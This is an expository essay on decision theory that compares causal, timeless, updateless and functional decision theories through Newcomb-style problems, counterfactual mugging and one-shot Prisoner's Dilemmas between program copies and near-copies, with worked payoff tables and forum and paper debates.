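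Alice and Bob similarly stand in front of the same boxes and hear the same announcement, but only Bob can be certain that he is not the simulation. Requiring agents to have the same state of knowledge would therefore support the commenters who called drnickbone's problem unfair, but it would also exclude some versions of Newcomb's problem. If a follower of CDT and a follower of EDT can both predict their own choices, they have different beliefs about what is in the opaque box before they choose. TDT's defenders could no longer use that case to show that one theory does better than another in the same problem.

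One could also say that XDT is right to take the transparent box, because its followers get $1,000 if it recommends that box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one. But the rival who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory one already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

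drnickbone's two-box problem is less general than the ten-box one. If Omega simulates a CDT agent instead, the simulated agent takes both boxes, box B is empty, and nobody can get more than $1,000. CDT therefore does as well as any theory in its own version of the problem. The forum post *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015) calls this kind of case an "anti-Newcomb problem". In the comments, its author makes the same observation about a new theory that the post proposes: $1,000 is the most that anyone can get in the version built around it.

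This hardly favours such theories. CDT is unbeaten in its own version only because the simulated CDT agent's choice left box B empty for everyone. TDT's followers get $1,000,000 in their own version, even though others get slightly more. Never being outperformed is therefore a poor standard for a decision theory, and the diagonal argument shows that no theory can meet it across all problems of this kind. Some theories may still do much better than others in the problems that agents actually meet, so the argument does not show that all theories are equally good.

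### An equal chance of simulating either theory

A commenter on *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* proposed a version that favours neither theory. Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. As before, it puts $1,000,000 in box B only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. The real agent does not learn how the coin landed.

The simulated TDT agent takes one box and the simulated CDT agent takes both, so box B is full half the time. A real TDT agent takes only box B and gets $500,000 on average, while a real CDT agent also takes the $1,000 in box A and averages $501,000. The commenter gave TDT's average as $500,500, which is too high because a TDT agent leaves box A behind. A later retelling of the problem gave the right figure for TDT but put CDT's average at $500,500, which is $500 too low.

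The CDT agent's result assumes the agent is certain it is not the simulation. If it thought it might be, it would have a causal reason to take one box, since its choice could then determine what Omega puts in box B.

The TDT agent can't improve its result by copying CDT. If it took both boxes, the simulated TDT agent would do so as well, and box B would always be empty. The table shows what a follower of one theory gets on average, depending on what both theories recommend:

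| | The other theory takes one box | The other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **This theory takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| **This theory takes both** | $501,000 | $1,000 |

A theory's followers get $499,000 more if it recommends taking one box, whatever the other theory recommends. CDT's mistaken advice to take both boxes therefore costs its own followers $499,000 and TDT's followers $500,000. CDT's followers finish $1,000 ahead only because they lose $1,000 less than TDT's followers do.

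The chances do not have to be equal. If Omega simulates a TDT agent with probability *p*, taking one box gains a TDT agent 1,000,000*p* dollars on average and costs it the $1,000 in box A, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is above one in a thousand. Even if Omega almost always simulates somebody else, a TDT agent that can't rule out being the simulation should leave the $1,000 behind, and a CDT agent that faces the same boxes will still end up with $1,000 more.

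## Choosing one policy for all copies: updateless and functional decision theory

So far, Alice has read her own comment and then tried to work out whether Bob's decision is linked to hers. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent instead decides what to do for every comment it might have had, and only then checks which one it has.

### A program, its input and its output

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In UDT, a program *S* has access to its own source code and receives an input *X*, which contains all its memories and sensory data. It chooses an output *Y* by working out what would follow if *S* returned each possible output on *X*.

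Any program that calls *S* with input *X* gets that output. The choice also affects programs that call a different routine that gives the same output as *S* on all inputs, or on some of them. The agent that behaves normally unless it sees a walrus is related to the original TDT agent in this way. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, with *S* running somewhere inside it. The agent has preferences about how this program runs and picks the output it expects to satisfy them best. A subroutine called "mathematical intuition" estimates the consequences of each output, but Dai left open how it would work.

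Dai's agent never discards the possibilities that its input rules out. This matters in a problem called counterfactual mugging. The agent has $100, and Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays on heads ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, or $5,050 on average. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. A UDT agent therefore pays even after seeing heads. A TDT agent, as Yudkowsky formulated the theory, updates on its observations before it calculates, so after seeing heads it gives no weight to the $10,000 and keeps its $100.

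### From one output to a whole mapping

Under Dai's original theory, now called UDT1, an agent chooses an output only for the input it has received. Dai assumed that agents doing this would follow the best overall strategy, but found an apparent counterexample in February 2010. In it, two copies of an agent have the same goals but receive different inputs, and they succeed only if their outputs differ. The best output for either input depends on the output for the other, so the copies can't work out which of them should give which output by considering one input at a time.

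*UDT1.01*, a later post on formalising the theory, compares an agent's versions in different situations to players in a game who all want the same thing. Such players can get stuck in an outcome that none of them can improve alone, although they could improve it together. Dai's solution, UDT1.1, is to put the input aside, evaluate every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, and look up the input in the best one. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives both versions formally:

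| Version | What the agent maximises | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| UDT1 | Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*), over outputs *Y* | The best *Y* |
| UDT1.1 | Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*), over mappings *f* | *f*(*X*) for the best *f* |

*E* is a possible history of all the programs that the agent cares about, *U* is the value of that history to the agent, and *M* is its probability according to the agent's mathematical intuition. The input *X* does not appear in the formula for UDT1.1, so two programs that differ only in their inputs do the same calculation and arrive at the same mapping, even if the mapping gives them different outputs.

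The drawback is that the number of possible policies can be very large. With two names and two moves there are only four, but an agent that chooses between two actions ten times, and makes one of two observations after each choice, has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, a number with 308 digits.

### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory*, a 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, bases the theory on a relation called subjunctive dependence. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. For example, if a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune multiply the same numbers, both depend on the same product, although neither affects the other. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidence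 does not create subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

An FDT agent supposes that its decision function has a different output, changes everything that subjunctively depends on that output, and holds everything else fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin, it considers how the reasoning they share should conclude, and cooperates because mutual cooperation is better for it than mutual defection.

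TDT gives the same answer for much the same reason. The two theories differ in how they use observations. Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT's rule as follows, where *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* is its diagram of what depends on what, *x* is its observation and *V* is the value of the outcome:

argmax (*a* in Actions) of Expected(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

The agent does not condition its probabilities on *x*. The observation only determines which node the agent sets, so an agent that observed *y* would set the node for FDT(*P*, *G*, *y*) instead. In counterfactual mugging, the FDT agent still calculates with a probability of one half for tails, and it pays.

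The published FDT rule chooses an action for one observation, as UDT1 does. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses policies, and that this matters in some problems with several agents. The problem with Alice and Bob is one of them. If the name is part of the observation, the agent's output on "Alice" and its output on "Bob" are two separate nodes. Adding a common cause above them does not help, as *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* explains, because setting a node by hand cuts the arrows leading into it, including the one from the common cause. UDT1.1 avoids this problem because the agent sets the policy rather than a single output.

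*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* suggests comparing theories by what an agent supposes to be different when it considers an option:

| Theory | What Alice supposes to be different | How she uses her name |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | The output of the computation she is running | Treats it as known before calculating |
| UDT1 | Her program's output on the input "Alice" | Uses it to find the output she is choosing |
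| FDT, as published | Her decision function's output on the observation "Alice" | Uses it to find the node she is setting |
| UDT1.1 | The whole mapping from names to moves | Ignores it until she has chosen the mapping |

An agent that chooses a policy still has to reason about outputs that its program does not give. Soares and Fallenstein treat policy selection and this kind of reasoning as separate ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares say that perhaps the largest open problem for FDT is the lack of a general method for finding subjunctive dependencies.

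### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that FDT's recommendations are terrible for people who already know what situation they are in. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and rarely threatens people who won't. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed and cannot change that by refusing.

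FDT's advice depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer misjudges people with probability *e*. People who would pay lose 1 − *e* dollars on average, and people who would refuse lose 1,000,000*e* dollars. Refusing is better only if *e* is below about one in a million. If the blackmailer were wrong 1% of the time, an FDT agent would pay. Schwarz's objection therefore applies only when the blackmailer is almost never wrong, but in that case an FDT agent does accept ruin rather than hand over a dollar.

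One commenter replied that an FDT agent cannot end up in this situation if the blackmailer is never wrong. If the blackmailer is occasionally wrong, the commenter said, the agent still does better overall. Schwarz said the examples had always involved fallible predictors, and agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average. But he thinks a better test is how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. A forum user, dxu, argued that a victim who refuses is probably only a hypothetical person the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

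Schwarz admits he cannot prove that his test is the right one. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the wider debate as an impasse between people who may be asking different questions. For the programs in this report, a natural question is what a programmer should write before the game starts, and Schwarz accepts that this question is sensible. FDT can answer it correctly without showing that someone already facing the blackmailer should refuse.

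In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents didn't have children in this situation, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT he therefore has children, while a follower of CDT with the same father stays childless and happy. The commenter objected that if every ancestor faced this choice, the chain could never have started. That objection does not apply to the version in which only the father faced it. But this version closely resembles drnickbone's problem, in which Omega simulates a TDT agent whoever is choosing. The CDT son benefits from his father's decision to have children, which a CDT agent would not have made, just as the CDT agent in drnickbone's problem benefits from a box that is full because of the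 simulated TDT agent's choice.

Schwarz also asks why FDT agents must suppose something mathematically impossible, when they could suppose that they are the kind of agent who chooses a certain option, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, the agent would also have to imagine that the predictor, who is examining its real function, predicts what the other function would do. The agent would then be supposing something impossible again.

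Schwarz would get twins to cooperate by making them care about each other. If each twin values the other's points as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each, one-sided defection 6 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other twin does, so even a CDT agent cooperates. But such an agent also cooperates with a piece of paper that reads "Defect" if it thinks the paper's owner will collect the 6 points. An FDT agent with selfish payoffs would defect against the paper but cooperate with its twin.

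### One program with two possible names

Policy choice gives a simple way to handle the comment. Alice and Bob become two runs of one program whose input includes a name. Suppose the organiser deals the names at random, so each player is equally likely to be Alice or Bob. The program has four policies to choose from:

| Policy | Alice gets | Bob gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
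| Defect as Alice, cooperate as Bob | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperate as Alice, defect as Bob | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent using UDT1.1 picks "always cooperate" because making its choice depend on the names would lower the average score by 2 points. It does not need to decide whether a different name makes Bob a different program.

UDT1 does not guarantee this. When Alice considers her output on "Alice", she may treat the output on "Bob" as fixed. Defecting then looks better by 1 point whatever Bob does. If Bob reasons the same way, they both get 1 point, the same score as the programs that kept their literal names.

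Names would help if *T*, the reward for exploiting a cooperator, were above 10. A policy under which one name defects and the other cooperates averages *T*/2, which would then be more than the 5 from mutual cooperation. If *T* were 12, the average would be 6. Private coins would also help above 10, but they would average only about 5.17 when *T* is 12, because two coins, unlike the two names, sometimes match.

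Either name could be the one that defects, but both programs would have to choose the same policy, for example by taking the first of the equally good policies on a shared list. That policy might require Bob to cooperate and get 0, although he could get 1 by defecting. UDT1.1 would have him cooperate anyway, for the same reason that it has an agent pay Omega after seeing heads. This is much more attractive if Bob could just as easily have been Alice. If his programmer chose the name and cares only about Bob's points, averaging over both names is hard to justify.

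Such differences are useful in the problem with ten boxes. *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* describes agents that compute a favourite number, either 1 or 2, from their full source code and always take the box with that number. Omega simulates one of these agents without revealing which. If the simulated agent takes box 1, the money goes into box 2, and vice versa. An agent therefore wins whenever its favourite number differs from the simulated agent's, which is half the time. If all the agents chose at random, they would win one time in ten. When TDT agents do this, other agents also win only half the time, because they do not know which box the simulated agent took.

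### Comparing every byte

A policy can also include a comparison of source code. In the discussion of drnickbone's original problems, a commenter suggested that a TDT agent should output a strategy rather than a number of boxes. The strategy could compare the agent's text with the simulated text byte by byte, and take both boxes if they differed. All the variants could output the same strategy, even though they would then take different boxes.

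This need not turn the variants into clique programs, as drnickbone feared it would, because a policy can use the comparison differently in different games. UDT1.1 would use it in Newcomb's problem, where doing so gains Bob $1,000. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would ignore differences in comments, because Alice and Bob would each lose 4 points if it acted on them. It could still defect against a program whose code differed in a more important way.

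### When Omega hides which variant it simulated

The comparison is no use if Omega does not reveal the simulated code. Suppose there are *k* variants of an agent, identical except for their comments. For each variant that plays, Omega picks one of the *k* at random, simulates it in the same problem, and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated variant takes only box B. Box A contains $1,000 as usual. A variant knows its own comment but cannot tell whether Omega simulated it or one of the others.

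If all the variants take one box, each gets $1,000,000. Now suppose that one variant takes both boxes and that its choice is not linked to the others' choices. It gains the $1,000 in box A. But there is a 1/*k* chance that Omega simulated this variant and left box B empty, which costs it $1,000,000/*k* on average. Switching is profitable once *k* exceeds 1,000:

| Number of variants | Average change for the variant that switches | Average change for each other variant |
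|---|---|---|
| 10 | −$99,000 | −$100,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| 2,000 | +$500 | −$500 |
| 1,000,000 | +$999 | −$1 |

With a million variants, the switch costs the others $999,999 in total. Each of them has the same reason to switch, whatever the rest do, and if they all switch, everyone gets $1,000. With more than 1,000 variants, the problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma with *k* players.

A policy chosen for all the variants can make some take both boxes and others take one, depending on their comments. If *m* of the *k* variants take both, the average payoff is 1,000,000 − 999,000*m*/*k* dollars, which is highest when *m* is 0, however many variants there are. If UDT1.1 gives each comment equal weight, it therefore has every variant take one box. But a programmer who controls only one of 2,000 variants, cares only about that variant's winnings and expects the others to take one box should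 make it take both.

A comment under Dai's post raises a similar problem, in which two people each design an AI to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against the other's AI without seeing its source code. If both people would defect themselves, it seems they should program their AIs to defect too, even if the AIs are otherwise updateless. The commenter tentatively suggested that an AI should do whatever its creator would have entered for that situation in a giant lookup table. The creator is also choosing a policy, but only for one AI, while UDT1.1 in the hidden-source problem chooses for every variant.

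*Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes a case in which even an agent choosing only for itself gets conflicting advice. Omega picks a program at random from an enormous set and tells it that it is playing against itself. Omega then fills the first box if that program takes one box. The player is also a program from the set, and it learns whether Omega picked it. A simplified version has only two programs in the set:

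| Player's program | Omega picks "one box against myself, otherwise both" | Omega picks "always both" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One box against myself, otherwise both" | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| "Always both" | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |

A programmer should submit "always both". But an agent that finds it is playing against itself, and treats its own output and the simulated one as a single node, expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both. They disagree because Omega's set contains both programs whichever one the programmer submits, so submitting a one-boxer does not make Omega more likely to pick a one-boxer. By contrast, in the hidden-source problem Omega picks from the variants that are actually playing, so a policy that makes more of them take one box makes a full box more likely.

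A variant in the hidden-source problem has a reason to take one box if more than one variant in a thousand, counting itself, would switch with it.

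## Near-copies whose decisions are only partly linked

The programs Alice and Bob differ only in a comment, so Alice can prove that Bob will make the same move. Most similar programs differ in ways that might change what they do. One may have an extra module or different information, and then neither can prove that their moves will match. Each has to estimate how closely the other's decision follows its own and decide whether that is close enough to justify cooperating.

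### Agreement without a link

In Yudkowsky's example of Andy and the rooms with differently coloured walls, the predictor runs a million simulations in rooms of the wrong colour, and 999 out of every 1,000 simulated Andys take only the opaque box. The predictor can then be 99.9% confident that the real Andy will do the same, though it hasn't proved that he will. Yudkowsky also imagines an Andy so evenly balanced that a few neurons could tip his decision, with 70% of the simulations going one way and 30% the other. Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely for someone who chooses for good reasons, since good reasons don't depend on the exact temperature of the room.

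Such percentages can be misleading in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each copy of Andy cooperates with probability 0.7, and only random disturbances in its own room determine whether it defects. Two copies then make the same move 58% of the time, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. But each copy has a 70% chance of meeting a cooperator whether it cooperates or defects. If 99.9% of the copies cooperate, two of them agree 99.8% of the time, and a copy that defects still almost always meets a cooperator and gets 6. To apply TDT, Andy needs to know what the other copies would do if the reasoning he shares with them came out differently, and he can't learn this from the rate of agreement.

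In a 2009 forum exchange, Wei Dai disputed Yudkowsky's claim that people who think all players will obviously defect must also think the players' decisions are highly correlated. Dai replied that if nobody smokes and nobody gets cancer, this doesn't show that smoking and cancer are correlated. Dai was right about statistics, since a correlation requires both variables to vary. But the outputs of two calculators multiplying 678 by 987 don't vary either, and they are linked because both calculators run the same computation. Universal defection therefore doesn't show whether the players' decisions are linked.

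### An arrow with a probability

Suppose a predictor is right 999 times out of 1,000. Yudkowsky represents this by drawing an arrow from the node for Andy's computation to an ordinary physical node for the prediction, and giving a probability for each prediction given each choice. Setting Andy's node to "one box" then gives an expected $999,000, and setting it to "both" gives an expected $2,000. A single node for Andy's choice and the prediction would wrongly make errors impossible. Two unconnected nodes would be worse, because nobody could then infer what is in the box from what Andy does.

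The arrow points away from Andy because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, while changing the prediction would not affect Andy. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that causal diagrams are the wrong tool for uncertainty about related pieces of mathematics. He says the rule must be abandoned if it ever makes an agent treat a world as likely when the agent could know it is improbable.

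The rule applies better to a predictor than to an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Alice and Bob are near-copies and neither predicts the other. Changing Alice's code would not change Bob's, so the argument for an arrow from Alice to Bob fails. An arrow from Bob to Alice would be just as justified, and a causal diagram can't contain both because it doesn't allow loops.

Yudkowsky briefly mentions a device that fits this case better, a gating variable that determines which computation the predictor runs. Andy can add this node if he thinks the predictor's computation probably matches his own. In the chewing-gum case, the gene plays this role by determining which decision procedure a person follows. For two near-copies, the gating variable can have one setting in which a single node determines both moves and another in which the moves are unrelated.

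### Why the threshold can be 0.6 or 0.2

Suppose a near-copy matches the agent's move with probability *p* and otherwise does the opposite. As with the psychological twin, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above 0.6.

Now suppose that a gate links the two decisions with probability *p*, and that an unlinked near-copy decides independently and cooperates with probability *q*. The expected payoffs are:

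- Cooperate: 5*p* + (1 − *p*) × 5*q*
- Defect: *p* + (1 − *p*) × (5*q* + 1)

Subtracting one from the other removes *q* and leaves 5*p* − 1. Cooperating therefore pays when *p* is above 0.2, however likely an unlinked near-copy is to cooperate. The table uses a *q* of 0.5:

| *p* | Otherwise opposite: cooperate / defect | Otherwise independent: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 / 5.5 | 2.75 / 3.25 |
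| 0.2 | 1 / 5 | 3 / 3 |
| 0.4 | 2 / 4 | 3.5 / 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 / 2 | 4.5 / 1.5 |

An agent that knows only that the other player is "40% similar" could therefore have good reason either to cooperate or to defect. The two calculations disagree because *p* is the probability that the moves match in one and the probability that the decisions are linked in the other. If *q* is 0.5, unlinked players match by chance half the time, so a 0.2 probability of a link gives a 0.6 probability of a match. In that case, the two thresholds describe the same situation.

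Both calculations depend on how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if the agent cooperates than if it defects. A player gains 5 if the other cooperates and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is the better choice if it raises the probability of the other's cooperation by more than one fifth. If the near-copy otherwise does the opposite, the increase is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If it otherwise acts independently, the increase is *p*. For the copies of Andy that defect only because of random disturbances, the increase is zero. In the same forum exchange, Yudkowsky similarly stated as a general rule that a TDT agent cooperates in the one-shot dilemma if and only if choosing that output makes the other player's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs.

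The independent case is usually more realistic for programs, because a program would need special code to do the opposite of another reliably. When the walrus agent sees a walrus, it stops playing the game normally, but it doesn't work out what the original agent would do and then reverse it. However, an agent that is told only how often its co-player matches it has to guess what happens in the remaining cases. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* describes language models that usually assumed a co-player who did not match them would defect, and occasionally that it would do the opposite of what they did.

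### Dai's defector among timeless agents

Dai described a game in which weakening the link between decisions seems to be an advantage. Omega has built two AIs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. One has the goal of making paperclips and the other has the goal of making staples. A designer submits a third AI, and Omega shows its source code to the other two. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling either one which opponent it has.

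Suppose the designer submits a CDT agent. A TDT agent that Omega picks is equally likely to face the other TDT agent, which will choose as it does, or the CDT agent, which will defect. Cooperating yields 2.5 on average and defecting yields 1, so both TDT agents cooperate. The CDT agent defects and gets 6 whenever it plays, while a TDT agent in its place would get 5. Designers should therefore submit a CDT agent even if they follow TDT. Dai added that a TDT agent playing in person would, if it could, first rewrite itself to defect.

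Entering a CDT agent stops being an advantage if too many designers do it. With two TDT agents and three CDT agents, each TDT agent has a one in four chance of facing the other, and it still cooperates. With five CDT agents, the chance falls to one in six, so the TDT agents defect and everyone gets 1.

Yudkowsky first replied that Dai's game was outside the class of problems for which he recommended TDT. The TDT agents respond to how the third agent's decision depends on theirs, so the third agent's payoff depends on its algorithm as well as its move. He also asked how the two TDT agents came to be in the game if submitting a CDT agent is always sensible. An agent can get away with defecting if its reasons are unusual, but not everyone can have unusual reasons for doing the same thing. If all small groups defect because they are small, they are reasoning alike and so amount to one large group.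 Deliberately adding randomness does not help, because other agents with the same motive will do it too.

Yudkowsky also suggested that the TDT agents might always defect if the designer submits a CDT agent. The designer would then get 1 by submitting CDT and 5 by submitting TDT. But carrying out this threat would reduce each TDT agent's average payoff from 2.5 to 1, so the threat helps them only if it changes what the designer submits. The designer could also try to commit to CDT first, leaving the TDT agents to choose their best response. Yudkowsky considered who goes first an open problem for the theory.

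He returned to the example in Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*. LDT, or logical decision theory, is Arbital's name for the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT. Suppose a newcomer plays one Prisoner's Dilemma against each of 98 LDT agents, who cooperate because most of their opponents are LDT agents too. An LDT newcomer cooperates and gets 490 points in total, while a CDT newcomer defects and gets 588. The LDT newcomer is still right to cooperate, because if it defected, the others would too, and it would get only 98.

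Arbital gives two replies. The first is that an agent called LDT-Prime, whose algorithm differs just enough that it doesn't see its move as linked to the others', would also get 588. This shows that the advantage doesn't come from CDT's way of reasoning, but it also means that being slightly different is an advantage. The second is that the test is unfair because only the LDT newcomer faces 98 opponents who mirror it. Arbital compares this to a $20 bill in the street, where Omega bombed an orphanage two days ago if LDT's output is to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves it, while the CDT agent takes it and believes that both had the same opportunity.

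The reply about fairness is reasonable and much the same as the reply to drnickbone's box problem. But a population where one kind of agent is common and another is rare is much less contrived than Omega's orphanage. Arbital acknowledges that the tournament looks fairly natural, and that even the orphanage example technically refutes the claim that LDT does well on a strictly wider class of fair problems than CDT does.

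### Beliefs that confirm themselves

In Dai's other example, three TDT agents, A, B and C, are identical except for their beliefs about how their decisions are linked. Two of them, picked at random, will again play without knowing whom they face. A and B are certain that their decisions are linked to each other, and all three are certain that C's decision is not linked to anyone's. C therefore defects. A and B cooperate, because each expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. C gets 6 whenever it plays, while A and B average 2.5.

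These beliefs are consistent with what happens, because A and B make the same move and C makes a different one. If all three had believed that their decisions were linked, they would have got 5 each, and that belief would have been consistent too. Dai noted that the agents don't need to be certain. With these payoffs, A and B cooperate if the average probability of a link with their possible opponents is above 0.2. For example, they could give their link with each other a probability of 0.5 and their links with C 0.1, which average 0.3. C's average would be 0.1, so it would still defect.

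Yudkowsky asked why A and B did not make their cooperation depend on C's. Dai answered that they would expect C to defect anyway. Yudkowsky thought this description was wrong to begin with A and B already cooperating without requiring anything of C. He argued that if all three start by expecting mutual defection, they have a strong motive to look for ways to escape it by linking their decisions. An agent maximising its payoff should then see that it might lose the others' cooperation if it doesn't link its decision to theirs.

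Dai found this reasonable but asked how the agents would create the links. They might all converge on the same obvious decision theory, but two agents with the same theory can still have different heuristics, goals and starting beliefs. Or they might deliberately make their moves depend on each other's, but this is difficult if neither knows the other's code. Dai considered both methods weak compared with being able to prove what one's source code is. Yudkowsky called these worries basically reasonable. His argument gives agents a reason to want a link, but they can't rely on one until it exists.

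Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these discussions, doubted that TDT agents should always cooperate, even when each knows that the other runs TDT. Like mutual cooperation, some other outcomes can't be improved for one player without harming the other. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other defects with probability *d*. The cooperator averages 5 − 5*d* and the other averages 5 + *d*. As long as *d* is below 0.8, both do better than they would if both defected. An agent in a stronger bargaining position might therefore hold out for nearly 5.8 and leave its partner with just over 1.

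Exact copies avoid this problem because each demands whatever the other demands. Near-copies might not, because if one has more patience or more allies, the same theory could imply that it should press for a larger share. Nesov did not know how to solve the bargaining problem, and he saw no good reason to assume that the solution would be for both to cooperate every time.

### How much of an agent has to match

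The philosopher Joe Carlsmith begins with two deterministic AI systems that are perfect copies of each other. They are in identical rooms far apart, each with a whiteboard. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too, so Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to defect and take the $1,000.

Carlsmith then supposes that the copying process introduces small errors, or that one system gets a blue hat and the other a red one. The two may no longer write the same things on their whiteboards, but he thinks they would still very likely press the same button, and that they should take this into account. He would say the same if someone had changed the copy's values, so that one system wanted to create utopias and the other wanted paperclips, as long as their choices were still correlated enough and the benefits of cooperation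 were large enough.

A light that tells one system that its copy has already chosen is much more likely than a hat to affect the decision, because some people who see such a light reason that the other player's choice is fixed and they may as well defect. The agent then has to ask whether cooperating after seeing the light still makes it more likely that the copy cooperated without seeing one.

Carlsmith also imagines practising with play money. Since nothing is at stake, the two systems might choose by counting letters or spinning around with their eyes closed, and small differences between them would soon lead to different choices. He therefore feels much less control over an imperfect copy. But he thinks it only matters how closely their choices match when the money is real, even if they don't match at any other time.

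Carlsmith's payoffs make cooperation unusually attractive. The $1,000 is only a thousandth of the $1,000,000, so cooperating is the better choice if the probability of a link is above 0.001. With payoffs of 5, 1, 6 and 0, that probability has to be above 0.2. A rough copy that is similar enough to justify cooperating in Carlsmith's example may therefore not be similar enough with these payoffs.

In a series of notes responding to Carlsmith, Nate Soares, who co-wrote the FDT paper, argued that Carlsmith's examples seem strange partly because they treat the whole person as the decision-maker. Two agents need identical minds to draw the same picture on their whiteboards, but to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma they need to share only the part that decides what to do. Soares describes himself as "a longer calculation" than the algorithm he follows. He gives the example of Omega's little sister,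 Omicron, who can't predict what he will draw but can easily work out that he will take one box.

On this view, a short calculation that both near-copies carry out controls what each of them does, and neither copy controls the other. Two people who recognise the same simple game might likewise do the same arithmetic and reach the same conclusion. How much of an agent has to match depends on how it decides. Soares says that someone who is still wavering over Newcomb's problem brings much more of their personality to the decision than he does, so a copy of just their general principles would be a poor guide to their choice. For programs, any difference in history that can affect an agent's choice can break the link, which favours designs that pass only a short summary to the part that chooses, as Alice's `summarise` function does.

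Soares also suggests splitting an uncertain case into one where the predictor is accurate and one where it is not, working out the best choice in each, and weighing the answers by their probabilities. The same method applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating is better by 4 if the decisions are linked, and defecting is better by 1 if they are not, so the two choices are equally good when the probability of a link is 0.2.

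Separating the linked and unlinked cases helps only if the agent's choice is not a clue to which case it is in. Suppose near-copies that reason normally are linked, while those with a particular fault are unlinked and tend to defect. An agent that notices itself leaning towards defection might then conclude that it has the fault and can safely defect. Yudkowsky's warning about unusual reasons applies here, because if a healthy agent used this argument, every healthy copy would use it too and defect. The argument is safe only if the agent can detect the fault without relying on its own inclination to defect.

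### Players that see only how different they are

Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study a game in which the players cannot read each other's code. Two people each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Before moving, each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are, possibly with random error. A mediator who wants the players to cooperate might provide this number. One version of the game has the payoffs 5, 1, 6 and 0.

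In the simplest example, each policy has a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each get a payoff of 5.

Suppose one person lowers her threshold to 0.9 in the hope of exploiting the other. The thresholds now differ by 0.1, so her policy defects whenever the error is above 0.8, which happens 20% of the time. The other policy defects whenever the error is above 0.9, which happens 10% of the time. She gains 0.2 by defecting and loses 0.5 from the other player's defections, so her average payoff falls from 5 to 4.7. The other policy's probability of defecting rises half as much as hers does, which is well above the one fifth needed to make cooperation worthwhile.

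As with programs that read each other's code, a causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because the choice of policy affects what the opponent sees. The policies don't need to reason about copies or logical nodes. But the number does not guarantee cooperation. Two thresholds of 0.3 are also an equilibrium, in which each policy cooperates 30% of the time and gets 2.2 on average. If both thresholds are zero or less, both policies always defect, and neither person can do better by changing only their own policy.

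Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which is a payoff of 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure needs only two values, 0 if both players submit the agreed policies and 1 if either submits anything else. Each agreed policy plays its part of the outcome when it receives 0 and punishes the other player when it receives 1. This works much like a clique program, except that whoever provides the measure does the comparison.

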